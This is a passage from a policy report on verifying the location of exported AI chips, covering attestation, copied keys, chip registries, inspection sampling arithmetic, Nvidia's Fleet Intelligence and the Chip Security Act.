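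An intruder at Nvidia could do similar damage, because Nvidia runs the services that judge the evidence, publish the reference values and report revoked certificates. Independent landmarks would not solve the location problem, because they would be timing replies signed with a key that the maker might have copied. A chip fingerprint would still be useful if a regulator had enrolled it, because the maker would have no stored secret to copy.

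### When the suspect owns the chip

The laboratory column is uncertain because Nvidia designed its protections for a different customer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that confidential computing should withstand, including software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connection between the CPU and the AI chip. They treat "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

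This is reasonable for a hospital that rents a chip from a cloud company and worries about a rogue administrator or another customer on the same machine. The cloud company has guards and locked doors, and it would lose its business if customers caught it dismantling chips to steal their data.

In export control, the suspect owns the chip and the building that houses it, so it can take the chip to a laboratory, work on it for months and practise on others. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern AI chip to probe it is difficult and will probably ruin it, because the package contains many dense layers. A company with 5,000 chips could still try, since it can do without a few.

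A smuggler can't destroy every chip to extract its key, because the chips have to work in Shenzhen while copies of their keys are used to answer attestation requests in Malaysia. Each chip also has its own key, so hiding 5,000 chips would take 5,000 successful extractions. A laboratory that managed one a day would need almost 14 years.

An attacker could remove this obstacle by finding a flaw that reveals many keys at once or by stealing a key that the maker uses to certify chips. A government might search for such a flaw for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which treats states as the main adversaries, considers protecting the private key the main security problem for location checks. It doubts that existing AI chips are secure enough against the best-resourced states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the hardware security problems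 "severe" and "unsolved" where an untrusted party controls the chip's surroundings.

Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers have already used physical access to extract secrets from the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix because the company considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position.

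These results are about processors and don't show that anyone can copy an AI chip's device key. But they do weaken the evidence about how a chip is used, because the server's CPU measures the customer's program. If the owner can forge the CPU's report, a verifier may believe that A-17 is training a shop's recommender system when the chip is training something else, even though A-17's own signature is genuine.

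Nertney and Mandakolathur's list of threats also applies to confidential-computing mode, whereas Fleet Intelligence attests Blackwell chips only outside that mode. The device key and secure boot protect the chip in both modes, but some other defences work only in confidential-computing mode, such as shutting off a debugging port used by engineers. A government that relied on the daily check would want Nvidia to state which attacks the check withstands in ordinary mode.

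### Defences against a copied key

If a maker learns that someone has copied a key, it can revoke the certificate, but copying is hard to detect. A verifier might receive replies that appear to come from the same chip in two countries, but a careful smuggler would keep the original away from the verifier. A raid is more likely to reveal the copying. If customs officers seize chip A-17 in Hong Kong on the day that a reply signed as A-17 passes the check in Malaysia, someone has copied its key.

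Revocation is also permanent for the chip, because the device key sits in fuses that nobody can rewrite. If a thief copied the key while the chip was away for repair, revocation would leave the innocent owner with a working chip but no valid signature, and an inspector would have to identify it another way. Revoking a whole batch because of a suspected flaw would put thousands of lawful owners in the same position. A weakness in the signature method itself could be worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that replacing a cryptographic method built into the hardware means replacing the hardware.

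An enclosure around the chip could make the key harder to reach. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone opens it, so it works only if an inspector or a camera later checks it. A more advanced enclosure erases the key or destroys the chip when someone tries to open it. The owner then can't use the key to send false answers, and the verifier will at least notice that the chip has stopped responding.

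*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a proposal of this kind called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. The paper estimates that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could add it to existing chips.

That looks optimistic for an enclosure that has to withstand a government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that enclosures protecting valuable AI models from the most capable attackers would have to go beyond FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic equipment, with active intrusion detection and defences against attackers who study a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. It lists a tamper-resistant module for a whole AI chip as a research goal. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*,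 also list anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

When a chip fails, somebody has to open the enclosure to replace it. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, and the regulator would have to trust or watch whoever carried them out.

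The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors some nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. Avellar suggests a similar system for data centres, with each camera in view of at least one other so that anyone who interferes with a camera is recorded. The cameras would sign their footage, because an operator could otherwise send AI-generated video. But the regulator would then have to protect another set of keys inside the operator's building.

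### Vouching for guarded sites

A laboratory attack requires access to the chip, so a verifier gains some confidence if it knows that a trustworthy organisation guards the machine. Ordinary attestation doesn't show who guards the machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation issue its own certificate for each processor it keeps, containing the processor's unique identifier. The verifier performs the usual attestation and then checks that the identifier in the processor's report matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

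The extra check of the organisation's own certificate stops an attacker from presenting a machine in a private laboratory as one in a well-guarded data centre. In Sakurai's tests, this check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke its certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a break-in, without waiting for the chip maker to act.

Intel has developed a similar system for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes expressing it in a common format, but the document is a draft, not an agreed standard. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company running the processor. All of these systems cover server processors. The idea could extend to AI chips, which also have unique identifiers, but building the records would require the chip makers' device lists or the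 owners' cooperation.

The more serious limitation is that the organisation vouches for itself. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines and leaves the organisation responsible for its own physical security. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but a shell company in Malaysia would certify that its chips were in a guarded building and wouldn't revoke the certificates after shipping the chips to China.

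For export control, the endorsement therefore has to come from someone other than the company under suspicion. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that Sakurai discusses, keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a visit by members. This is harder for one dishonest company to abuse, but it can mean site visits again. A regulator could accept self-endorsement from companies with a lot to lose and ask for an outside witness from everyone else.

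### When no answer comes

Producing a false answer takes skill, but anyone can keep a chip from answering by unplugging a network cable. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude this from Nvidia's threat model, because no software can stop an operator from cutting the power or the connection. A chip that doesn't answer may have been diverted, but there are also innocent causes, and the regulator has to tell them apart.

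Resellers have an especially good excuse for chips that produce no signature, because a chip can pass through several warehouses before anyone switches it on. Avellar describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. If a reseller claims that 500 chips are still in stock, the verifier has no signatures to check the claim against, and the chips could be on their way to China.

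A regulator can make this excuse harder to keep using by setting a date for each chip's first reply. A reseller who needs more time would have to show the chips on a live video call or send in a few that the regulator picked at random. These checks work without the whole stock running, but they require a list of the chips the reseller received.

The regulator can check other excuses against outside evidence. If the owner has sent a chip back to the maker for repair, the maker should have a record of the return. If the owner says 100 of 1,000 chips broke down in a year, the regulator can compare that with the four or five expected at the supercomputing centre's failure rate. And if a server still responds while its chips don't, a power cut at the site can't be the reason.

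A firewall may block the verifier's messages for innocent reasons, and the owner can usually fix this by letting them through. A military contractor or a hospital might refuse for security reasons. It could instead run a verifier inside its own network and send out the signed results, but then the regulator would need someone to confirm that the timing equipment was where it should be.

### Chips that nobody has declared

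A verifier can notice that a chip has failed to respond only if it knows the chip exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips existed worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

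Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, either. Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A smaller site is hard to distinguish from an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that if smaller numbers of chips become dangerous, the search for hidden chips will fail sooner than other kinds of monitoring.

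Attestation could help to count these chips, though it can't find them. Nvidia keeps the public key of every H100 it makes, so it could check which chips have never replied. If it had made a million chips of one model and 800,000 had replied, 200,000 would be unaccounted for. With a chip registry, investigators would also know who last bought each one. The count would leave out older chips without device keys and chips from makers that don't take part.

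Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips that were already missing when tracking began. That would be a large improvement, but it depends on the chips staying in monitored buildings after delivery.

Avellar notes that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency learned from this and later began to look at a broad range of information about each country. Officials who check AI chips remotely could make the same mistake if they took prompt replies from every listed chip as evidence that no others existed.

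### What a reply does to suspicion

Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 declared sites, and 5% of them have diverted their chips. That makes 500 diverted sites and 9,500 compliant ones. A site gives a valid reply only if all its listed chips answer correctly. Suppose 99% of compliant sites give a valid reply, and so do 20% of diverted sites, perhaps because those sites have found a way to relay the question. All of these percentages are invented.

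Before the check, every site has a 5% chance of having diverted its chips. The regulator receives valid replies from 9,405 compliant sites and 100 diverted ones, so a site that replies has about a 1% chance of being diverted. Of the 495 sites that don't reply, 95 are compliant and 400 are diverted, which puts the chance for a silent site at 81%.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If *p* is the share of sites that are diverted, *f* the share of diverted sites that give a valid reply, and *c* the share of compliant sites that do, then:

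P(diverted, given a valid reply) = *p* × *f* / (*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

P(diverted, given silence) = *p* × (1 − *f*) / (*p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

| Valid replies from compliant sites | Valid replies from diverted sites | Chance of diversion after a valid reply | Chance of diversion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 1% | 81% |
| 99% | 90% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.2% | 30% |

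In the middle row, diverters can fake 90% of replies, perhaps by copying keys. A valid reply then lowers the probability that a site is diverted only from 5% to 4.6%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it. Silence is still suspicious, but only 50 of the 500 diverted sites are silent, and the other 450 pass.

In the last row, diverters are no better at faking replies than before, but 10% of compliant sites fail to answer because of firewalls, repairs and poor connections. The chance that a silent site is diverted falls to 30%, about the same as when diverters could fake most replies. The regulator is in a much better position than in that case, though, because all 400 silent diverted sites are still on its list, along with 950 honest ones it needs to clear.

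Waiting would help to clear the compliant sites. If nine in ten of the silent compliant sites fixed their problem within a month, 95 would still be silent. If the 400 diverted sites stayed silent, the chance of diversion among the remaining silent sites would rise back to 81%. But waiting would also give the diverters another month to use the chips or move them.

Repeating the check does much less to expose a diverter that can fake a reply. A site with a working relay or a copied key will probably pass every week, so ten valid replies from it may provide little more evidence than one. If each diverted site instead had an independent 20% chance of passing each week, only 4% would pass twice in a row.

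The results also depend on the initial 5%, and nobody knows the true figure for real data centres. With the reply rates in the first row, starting from 1% would lower the chance of diversion after silence from 81% to about 45%. A regulator might start with a higher figure for a new reseller in Malaysia than for a large American cloud company, and so treat the same silence differently.

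## How many site visits can remote checks save?

Officers who pick sites at random will spend most of their time in data centres where nothing is wrong. In the example of 10,000 sites, 100 random visits would find about five sites that had diverted their chips, compared with about 81 for 100 visits to silent sites. Mulligan argues that even an imperfect location check is worth having because an early warning lets BIS act faster and choose its targets better.

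Remote checks can also shorten the visit itself. An officer could connect a laptop to the site's network, send every chip a nonce and compare the signed replies with a list, instead of walking the aisles to read labels. Shavit describes a chip inspection as confirming the serial number, reading the chip's logs and looking for signs of tampering. A signed reply can replace the serial number check and perhaps the log reading, but somebody still has to look at the chip for signs of tampering. The officer also has to rule out a relay to chips elsewhere, since the site's network may lead out of the building. Unplugging the outside connection and repeating the check would stop most relays, but not one that used a hidden radio link.

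Remote checks can alert the regulator to problems between visits. If an officer visits once a year, an owner who ships the chips abroad just after a visit has almost 12 months before anyone looks again. With daily checks, the chips' replies would be overdue within a day. The record of replies can also help officers choose which chips to examine. An owner who wants to extract a device key has to take the chip to a laboratory, where it can't do its normal work or answer from its usual place. If A-17 stops replying for three weeks and then resumes, an officer might want to examine it, even if every reply since then has been valid.

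Finally, a regulator can use the replies to reconcile inventories by comparing the chips on record with the chips that respond. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) reports that Nvidia's remote checks would let BIS confirm that chips are still in the data centre named on the export licence.

### What a chip registry has to record

All of this depends on a chip registry. Without one, the regulator doesn't know which chips should respond, and an officer who gets 780 signed responses in a data centre can't tell whether there should have been 800.

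El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork that gave their destinations as Malaysia and Singapore. A registry based on that paperwork would have listed the servers in the wrong countries. It would still have been useful, because the regulator would have expected replies from Malaysia and Singapore and could have asked why none came.

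The first entry for each chip in a registry is the easiest to make. Shavit considers ownership tracking feasible because the most advanced chips all come from a few companies, which can report every chip they make. The entry would need the identifier that appears in the chip's signed report, the serial numbers printed on its board and server, the chip model, the buyer and the address. After that, the registry stays accurate only if it records what happens to the chip.

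Resale is the change that smugglers exploit most. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes a duty to notify BIS. According to CNAS (2025), which published the paper, BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. It would help if the buyer had to confirm the sale and the new address, and if the seller stayed responsible until the chip had replied from that address. Otherwise a seller could avoid further questions by naming a shell company as the buyer.

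Repairs cause another problem, because the owner may get back a different chip. If a technician replaces the AI chip but keeps the board, the printed serial number stays the same while the device key changes. The new chip then looks like an unauthorized replacement, and the old one, which the maker may repair and sell to someone else, is no longer in the record. The registry therefore has to show when the chip left, who has it, when it is due back and the identifier of the chip that was returned.

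The most tempting lie for an owner is to report working chips as scrapped, because nobody expects a scrapped chip to reply to a remote check. An owner could report 100 working chips as scrapped and ship them to Shenzhen. At the American supercomputing centre's failure rate of about 0.45% a year, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so reporting 100 would look odd but 60 might not. The regulator could ask for proof, such as a receipt from the maker or a recycler's record of destroying each chip. It should also keep the identifiers of scrapped chips indefinitely, so that it notices if one replies.

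### From 294 checks to five

Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips, and owners have secretly diverted 100 of them. An officer picks chips at random and checks whether each one is where it should be. The first has a 99% chance of being in place. Each chip that the officer clears leaves one fewer compliant chip to draw, so the chance that *n* checks find nothing is:

P(nothing found) = 9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × 9,898/9,998 × … (*n* fractions)

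After 100 random checks, the regulator still has a 36% chance of having found no diverted chips. It needs 294 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose the regulator first sends a question to all 10,000 chips, and 200 don't reply: all 100 diverted chips and another 100 with ordinary problems, such as a firewall or a broken fan. If the regulator checks only those 200, the chance of finding no diverted chips in five checks is 100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198 × 97/197 × 96/196, or 3%. With four checks the chance would be 6%, so five are needed.

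The difference is even larger if the regulator wants to find all the diverted chips. The 294 random checks would find about three of the 100 on average, while checking the 200 silent chips would find them all.

These savings disappear if the diverted chips can fake their replies. The table holds the number of silent chips at 200 and varies how many of them are diverted.

| Diverted chips that fake a valid reply | Diverted chips among the 200 silent | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
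|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 of the silent chips |
| 50 | 50 | 11 of the silent chips |
| 90 | 10 | 51 of the silent chips |
| 100 | 0 | 288 of the 9,800 chips that pass |

Remote checks still save most of the site visits when nine in ten diverted chips can fake a reply, because the officer can find the remaining tenth by visiting the chips that stay silent. In the last row, where every diverted chip can fake a reply, remote checks save almost no visits. The officer would visit the silent chips, find them all in place, and then need to visit 288 chips chosen at random from those that had passed.

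The regulator can't tell in advance which row applies, so to have a 95% chance in every case it would have to keep making about as many random visits as before. A cheaper compromise would be to visit all the silent chips it can and add, say, 50 random visits a year to chips that pass the remote check. If all 100 diverted chips were faking their replies, these random visits would have a 40% chance of finding one in the first year and a 92% chance within five years. If the regulator instead announced that it would visit only silent chips, any smuggler with a working relay could avoid inspection.

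The arithmetic assumes that the registry is complete, that the owner can't predict which chips the officer will pick, and that an officer who looks for a missing chip always notices that it is missing. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case put the last assumption in doubt. If officers noticed only 80% of the time, the random approach would need about 370 checks instead of 294, and the targeted approach would need six instead of five.

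The number of random checks needed depends more on the share of chips diverted than on the size of the fleet. If 10,000 of a million chips were diverted, about 300 checks would still be enough, but if only 100 were diverted, the regulator would need about 29,500. Remote checks would greatly reduce that number, although false alarms would grow with the fleet. If 1% of compliant chips were silent, there would be about 10,000 of them alongside the 100 diverted ones, and the regulator would need to check about 300 silent chips to find a diverted one.

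### Visits go to sites

The biggest simplification in these figures is that they count chips rather than site visits. Once an officer is at a site, checking a second chip takes much less work than checking the first. The number of visits therefore depends on how many sites the diverted chips come from.

Suppose the 10,000 chips are at 100 sites with 100 chips each, and the officer checks every chip at each site. Each site has about one of the 100 chips that are silent for ordinary reasons.

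| Source of the 100 diverted chips | Random site visits for a 95% chance of finding one | Site visits if all the diverted chips are silent |
|---|---|---|
| All from one site | 95 | 1 |
| Ten from each of ten sites | 25 | 1 |
| One from every site | 1 | 1 |

If a single site has diverted all its chips, an officer making random visits has to go to almost every site to be confident of including that one. Choosing 294 chips at random wouldn't help, since they would be spread over about 95 sites. After a remote check, the site stands out immediately because 100 of its chips don't respond, compared with about one at each of the other sites.

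This case also most resembles the smuggling Grunewald described, in which a shell company imports a whole shipment and then disappears. The officer may find an empty office at the registered address and have no chips to count.

In the last row, remote checks don't save any trips, because every site is missing a chip. They do shorten each visit, since the officer can look for two silent chips instead of checking all 100. But a site missing one chip in 100 can easily claim that it broke, and a regulator probably wouldn't send anyone abroad over two silent chips. A patient smuggler could collect chips this way, though buying one from each of 100 data centres involves many more people than setting up a shell company.

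Real sites vary in size. If the regulator gave a site with 50 chips the same chance of a visit as one with 5,000, it would waste much of its time on small sites. If it chose sites in proportion to their number of chips, it would rarely visit the small ones, and a smuggler could use many of them. A sensible plan would combine the two methods and give extra weight to new resellers and to sites with gaps in their replies.

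### An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's

Shavit did a similar calculation in 2023 to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run. Inspectors would use the random copies of model weights that his proposed firmware would save. They would need to find only one chip that took part in the run, because its log would contain evidence.

For a run that lasts a year, his formula comes to:

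Chips to inspect per year = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *u* × *v*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *u* is the share of chips that took part, and *v* is the chance that a participating chip saved a copy of the weights during a monitoring period. Shavit assumed one copy every ten days on average and a 30-day monitoring period, which makes *v* about 95%.

A training run of about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If they belonged to a company with 100,000 chips, *u* would be 0.314%, and inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would need only about ten H100s for a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 of the company's chips for the same chance. Sampling therefore works much better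 for enormous runs than for small ones, as it does for diversions.

Shavit then applied the method worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He found that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of this size. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

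One thousand chips per inspector is a guess, but it looks achievable. BIS officers made close to 150 visits each in fiscal 2025, so they would have to examine about seven chips per visit to reach 1,000. If every chip required its own trip, the same work would take about 1,550 officers. Shavit suggested visiting a site when several of the selected chips were there, and otherwise moving the chips to a neutral inspection centre. Operators who don't want inspectors in their buildings might prefer to send the servers to a centre, and could remove the storage drives first.

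Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about twice as many as Shavit assumed. If those chips were as fast as he expected, the inspectorate would double to about 470 people. Splitting one secret run among several companies or countries wouldn't require more inspectors, because Shavit allowed for such collusion by treating all the world's chips as one fleet.

His inspectors would also look for physical damage, which he expected most attacks on a chip to leave and which a signed reply can't show. In export control, officers who open servers for the 50 random checks can also look for signs that someone has tried to extract a key, even if the chips have always replied. A copied key might pass remote checks for years, so these inspections may be the best chance of discovering it.

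### Video calls and outside auditors

Avellar, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that regulators combine remote checks with site visits. Delay-based checks would cover the chips routinely, and an anomaly would lead to a remote video inspection or a visit. None of these methods stops a violation by itself, so BIS would still have to investigate and, if it confirmed the violation, impose a penalty.

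In a video inspection, an auditor tells an employee with a camera where to go in the data centre and which cabinets to open, which makes a prepared recording less useful. But one server hall looks much like another, so the video doesn't prove that the hall is in Johor rather than Shenzhen. The auditor could also ask the employee to unplug a particular server and see whether its chip stops replying. That would catch a crude attempt to relay replies from a chip elsewhere, but an accomplice watching the call could disconnect that chip at the same moment.

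Video is probably better at clearing honest owners than at catching dishonest ones. In the earlier example of 200 silent chips, half of them diverted, suppose that video calls clear 80 of the 100 compliant chips and that smugglers stage convincing videos for ten of the diverted ones. Officers would then have 110 chips left to check, 90 of them diverted. But they would never look for the other ten if the regulator cancelled visits after a good video. The regulator should therefore use video to postpone visits more often than to cancel them, and should occasionally visit a site that has just passed.

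Outside auditors could make the site visits that BIS doesn't have the staff for. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit independent firms to carry out checks, as an alternative to doing them itself or leaving them to the exporter. No such system exists yet. An auditor with an office in Kuala Lumpur could visit a local data centre several times a year, at the exporter's or the owner's expense, and wouldn't have to arrange each visit through an embassy.

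Auditors may be lenient because they want to keep their customers. Audits can also be faked. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two cases from March 2026 in which smugglers used fake audits, shell companies and intermediaries in South-East Asia to obtain American hardware. An auditor's certificate is therefore weak evidence unless BIS knows who the auditor is and has some way to find out when the auditor lies.

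BIS could choose the auditor for each site, so that owners couldn't pick a lenient one. It could also repeat some of the audits itself. If a corrupt auditor approved 20 empty sites and BIS revisited a random 10% of all audited sites, it would have about an 88% chance of visiting at least one of the 20. The auditor would then lose its accreditation and all its other customers. This works less well against an auditor who lies only once, for a very large bribe.

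Signed replies would make auditors easier to supervise. BIS could send a fresh nonce during the audit and require the auditor to collect the replies on site with the outside connection unplugged. The auditor could still lie about unplugging it, but would have to arrange a working relay instead of just signing a form.

Some data centres will need site visits however good remote checks become. Chips in an air-gapped data centre can't respond to a landmark because they have no outside connection. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits of such data centres instead. If many owners chose that option, demand for visits could rise. A smuggler would also have a reason to claim that a data centre was air-gapped.

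### What the alternatives cost

The most direct comparison comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded that the two best ways to locate AI chips were physical inspections and ping-based location verification, another name for the delay-based kind. A companion cost-benefit analysis found the ping-based method more cost-effective. CSET expects the most effective system to combine it with a small number of inspections.

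CSET's summary of the analysis gives this ranking without the prices or assumptions behind it, and the ranking could depend heavily on both. Estimates from other sources show how much they could affect it.

| Method | Approximate cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based checks | $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | Every connected chip, as often as the regulator likes |
| Site visit by a BIS officer | $2,000 in staff time, plus travel and analysts' hours | One site on one day |
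| Mailing in chips | $10.9 million a year for 500 chips, $11.8 million for 5,000 | The selected chips, which inspectors can examine closely |

Delay-based checks cost very little per chip. If a million chips replied every day, even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, would come to about three cents a reply. But landmarks cost the same whether or not they replace any visits. At $2,000 a visit, $12.5 million would pay for 6,250 visits, more than three times the number of checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025 for all types of goods. The lower estimate, $2.5 million, would pay for 1,250 visits.

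Counting only staff time, the system would have to replace between 1,250 and 6,250 visits a year to pay for itself. BIS doesn't make that many visits to AI chips now, so remote checks at these prices would increase its spending. If travel and analysis brought the full cost of a visit to $10,000, the range would fall to between 250 and 1,250 visits. If IAPS was right in 2024 that a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, it would pay for itself by replacing fewer than 200 visits a year, even at $2,000 each.

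The comparison changes if the regulator wants a certain level of confidence rather than a smaller budget. In the example with 100 sites, one diverter and no faked replies, remote checks cut the number of visits from 95 to one. That would save about $188,000 in staff time, which is less than the landmarks would cost. But the same landmarks could serve thousands of other sites. BIS had 11 officers abroad in 2025, and no budget it was likely to get would have let it visit nearly all of those sites.

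Avellar makes the related point that a check can be worth having even if some smugglers evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. A smuggler who now needs a shell company and a forwarding address would also need a relay, or a laboratory that could copy keys. The cost-benefit calculation should include the shipments that smugglers abandon because of the added expense, but these will be hard to count.

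## Who runs these checks now, and what do US rules require?

Nvidia provides the remote checks that data centres now use on its chips, while BIS relies on licences and site visits. BIS's 2026 rules on AI chips require documents from companies and, for some chips bound for China, a laboratory test. Congress may soon require some way to check where exported chips are.

### From maintenance tool to audit tool

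In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software behind Fleet Intelligence as an optional maintenance tool. Operators could install it to spot overheating, surges in power use and failing parts, and to produce reports on the chips they owned. Nvidia didn't mention smuggling or export controls in the announcement, but it said its chips contained no tracking hardware, backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely).

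Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was available by May 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post from that month in which Nvidia offered the service for viewing a GPU fleet, monitoring its health and cryptographically verifying its integrity.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

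The announcement gave no deadline, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures. The announcement doesn't mention refusing further sales, the obvious penalty, which would hurt a company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips.

Nvidia also didn't say whether an audit would use the software's delay-based estimate of a chip's location or the compute zone that the operator picks from a menu. The estimate could at least rule out some distant places, but the compute zone is only the operator's claim.

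It is also unclear what BIS would receive. According to Nvidia's announcement, the tool lets *customers* verify their products for audits. BIS might choose the nonces and get the signed results straight from Nvidia, or it might see only a report the customer prepared, which would make cheating much easier.

### Who is covered so far

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. A total of 100,000 would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates there are worldwide. That estimate includes other makers' chips, but even if Nvidia had made only half of them, its service would cover about 1% of Nvidia's share.

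Even fewer chips may give signed replies, because the service attests only Blackwell and newer chips. A neocloud that runs H100s, which predate Blackwell, could install the software, comply with Nvidia's requirement and still send BIS unsigned serial numbers.

Until now, operators have also joined by choice. A company that volunteers for monitoring is probably not smuggling chips to China, so results from the first 100,000 chips are weak evidence of how well the tool catches smugglers. The requirement could change that, but it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. An American neocloud with a data centre in Johor appears to be exempt, as do universities, ordinary companies and resellers. Shell companies that import chips for smugglers may never run a data centre.

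Some resellers may adopt the tool anyway. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. BIS could reach resellers and other buyers that Nvidia's requirement leaves out by making enrolment a condition of a licence. BIS (2026) didn't offer or require this when it announced its November rule.

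Host governments can also collect useful evidence. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could use import figures to help estimate how many chips should respond to a remote check, and power use to roughly check the responses. If the responses showed 10,000 busy H100s at a site that drew only two megawatts instead of about ten, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

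### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026. It applies to advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

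The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the department. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the bill expressly allows periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible examples, none of which would switch a chip off. A legal attestation is a declaration by a company, not a signed report from a chip.

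The same law could therefore lead to daily signed replies or to an annual stocktake. A declaration alone would cost the least, but it would hardly provide the reliable verification the bill demands, because a smuggler can easily sign a false one.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back, or borrow some, before the auditor arrives. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the department could require surprise visits in its regulations, since the quoted definition doesn't rule them out. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones.

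The phrase "feasible and appropriate" may matter more. The department must use techniques that meet that standard on the day the bill becomes law. This protects companies from having to invent new hardware within a year, but it could also let them argue against anything stronger than existing tools. Those tools include signed replies for Blackwell chips, but a company could argue that only an inventory or a site visit was feasible for H100s in ordinary mode.

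The bill would also require BIS to report to Congress on how effective the mechanisms were. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would have to give the department information on request. This information could help fill gaps in a chip registry, because BIS may otherwise have no record of chips resold within a country.

CBO estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, each costing an average of $240,000 a year, to write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports. These tasks don't include site visits, and CBO's estimate includes no money for landmark servers. At the highest estimate, those servers would cost more in one year than the ten employees would in five.

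The estimate also leaves out most of what companies would spend on the mechanisms. Under the budget rules that CBO follows, conditions for getting or keeping an export licence don't count as a mandate on business. CBO did consider the duty to supply information, and expected it to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a major mandate. The $12 million covers only ten officials, so Congress can learn very little from it about what a working system would cost.

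### The bill's route through Congress

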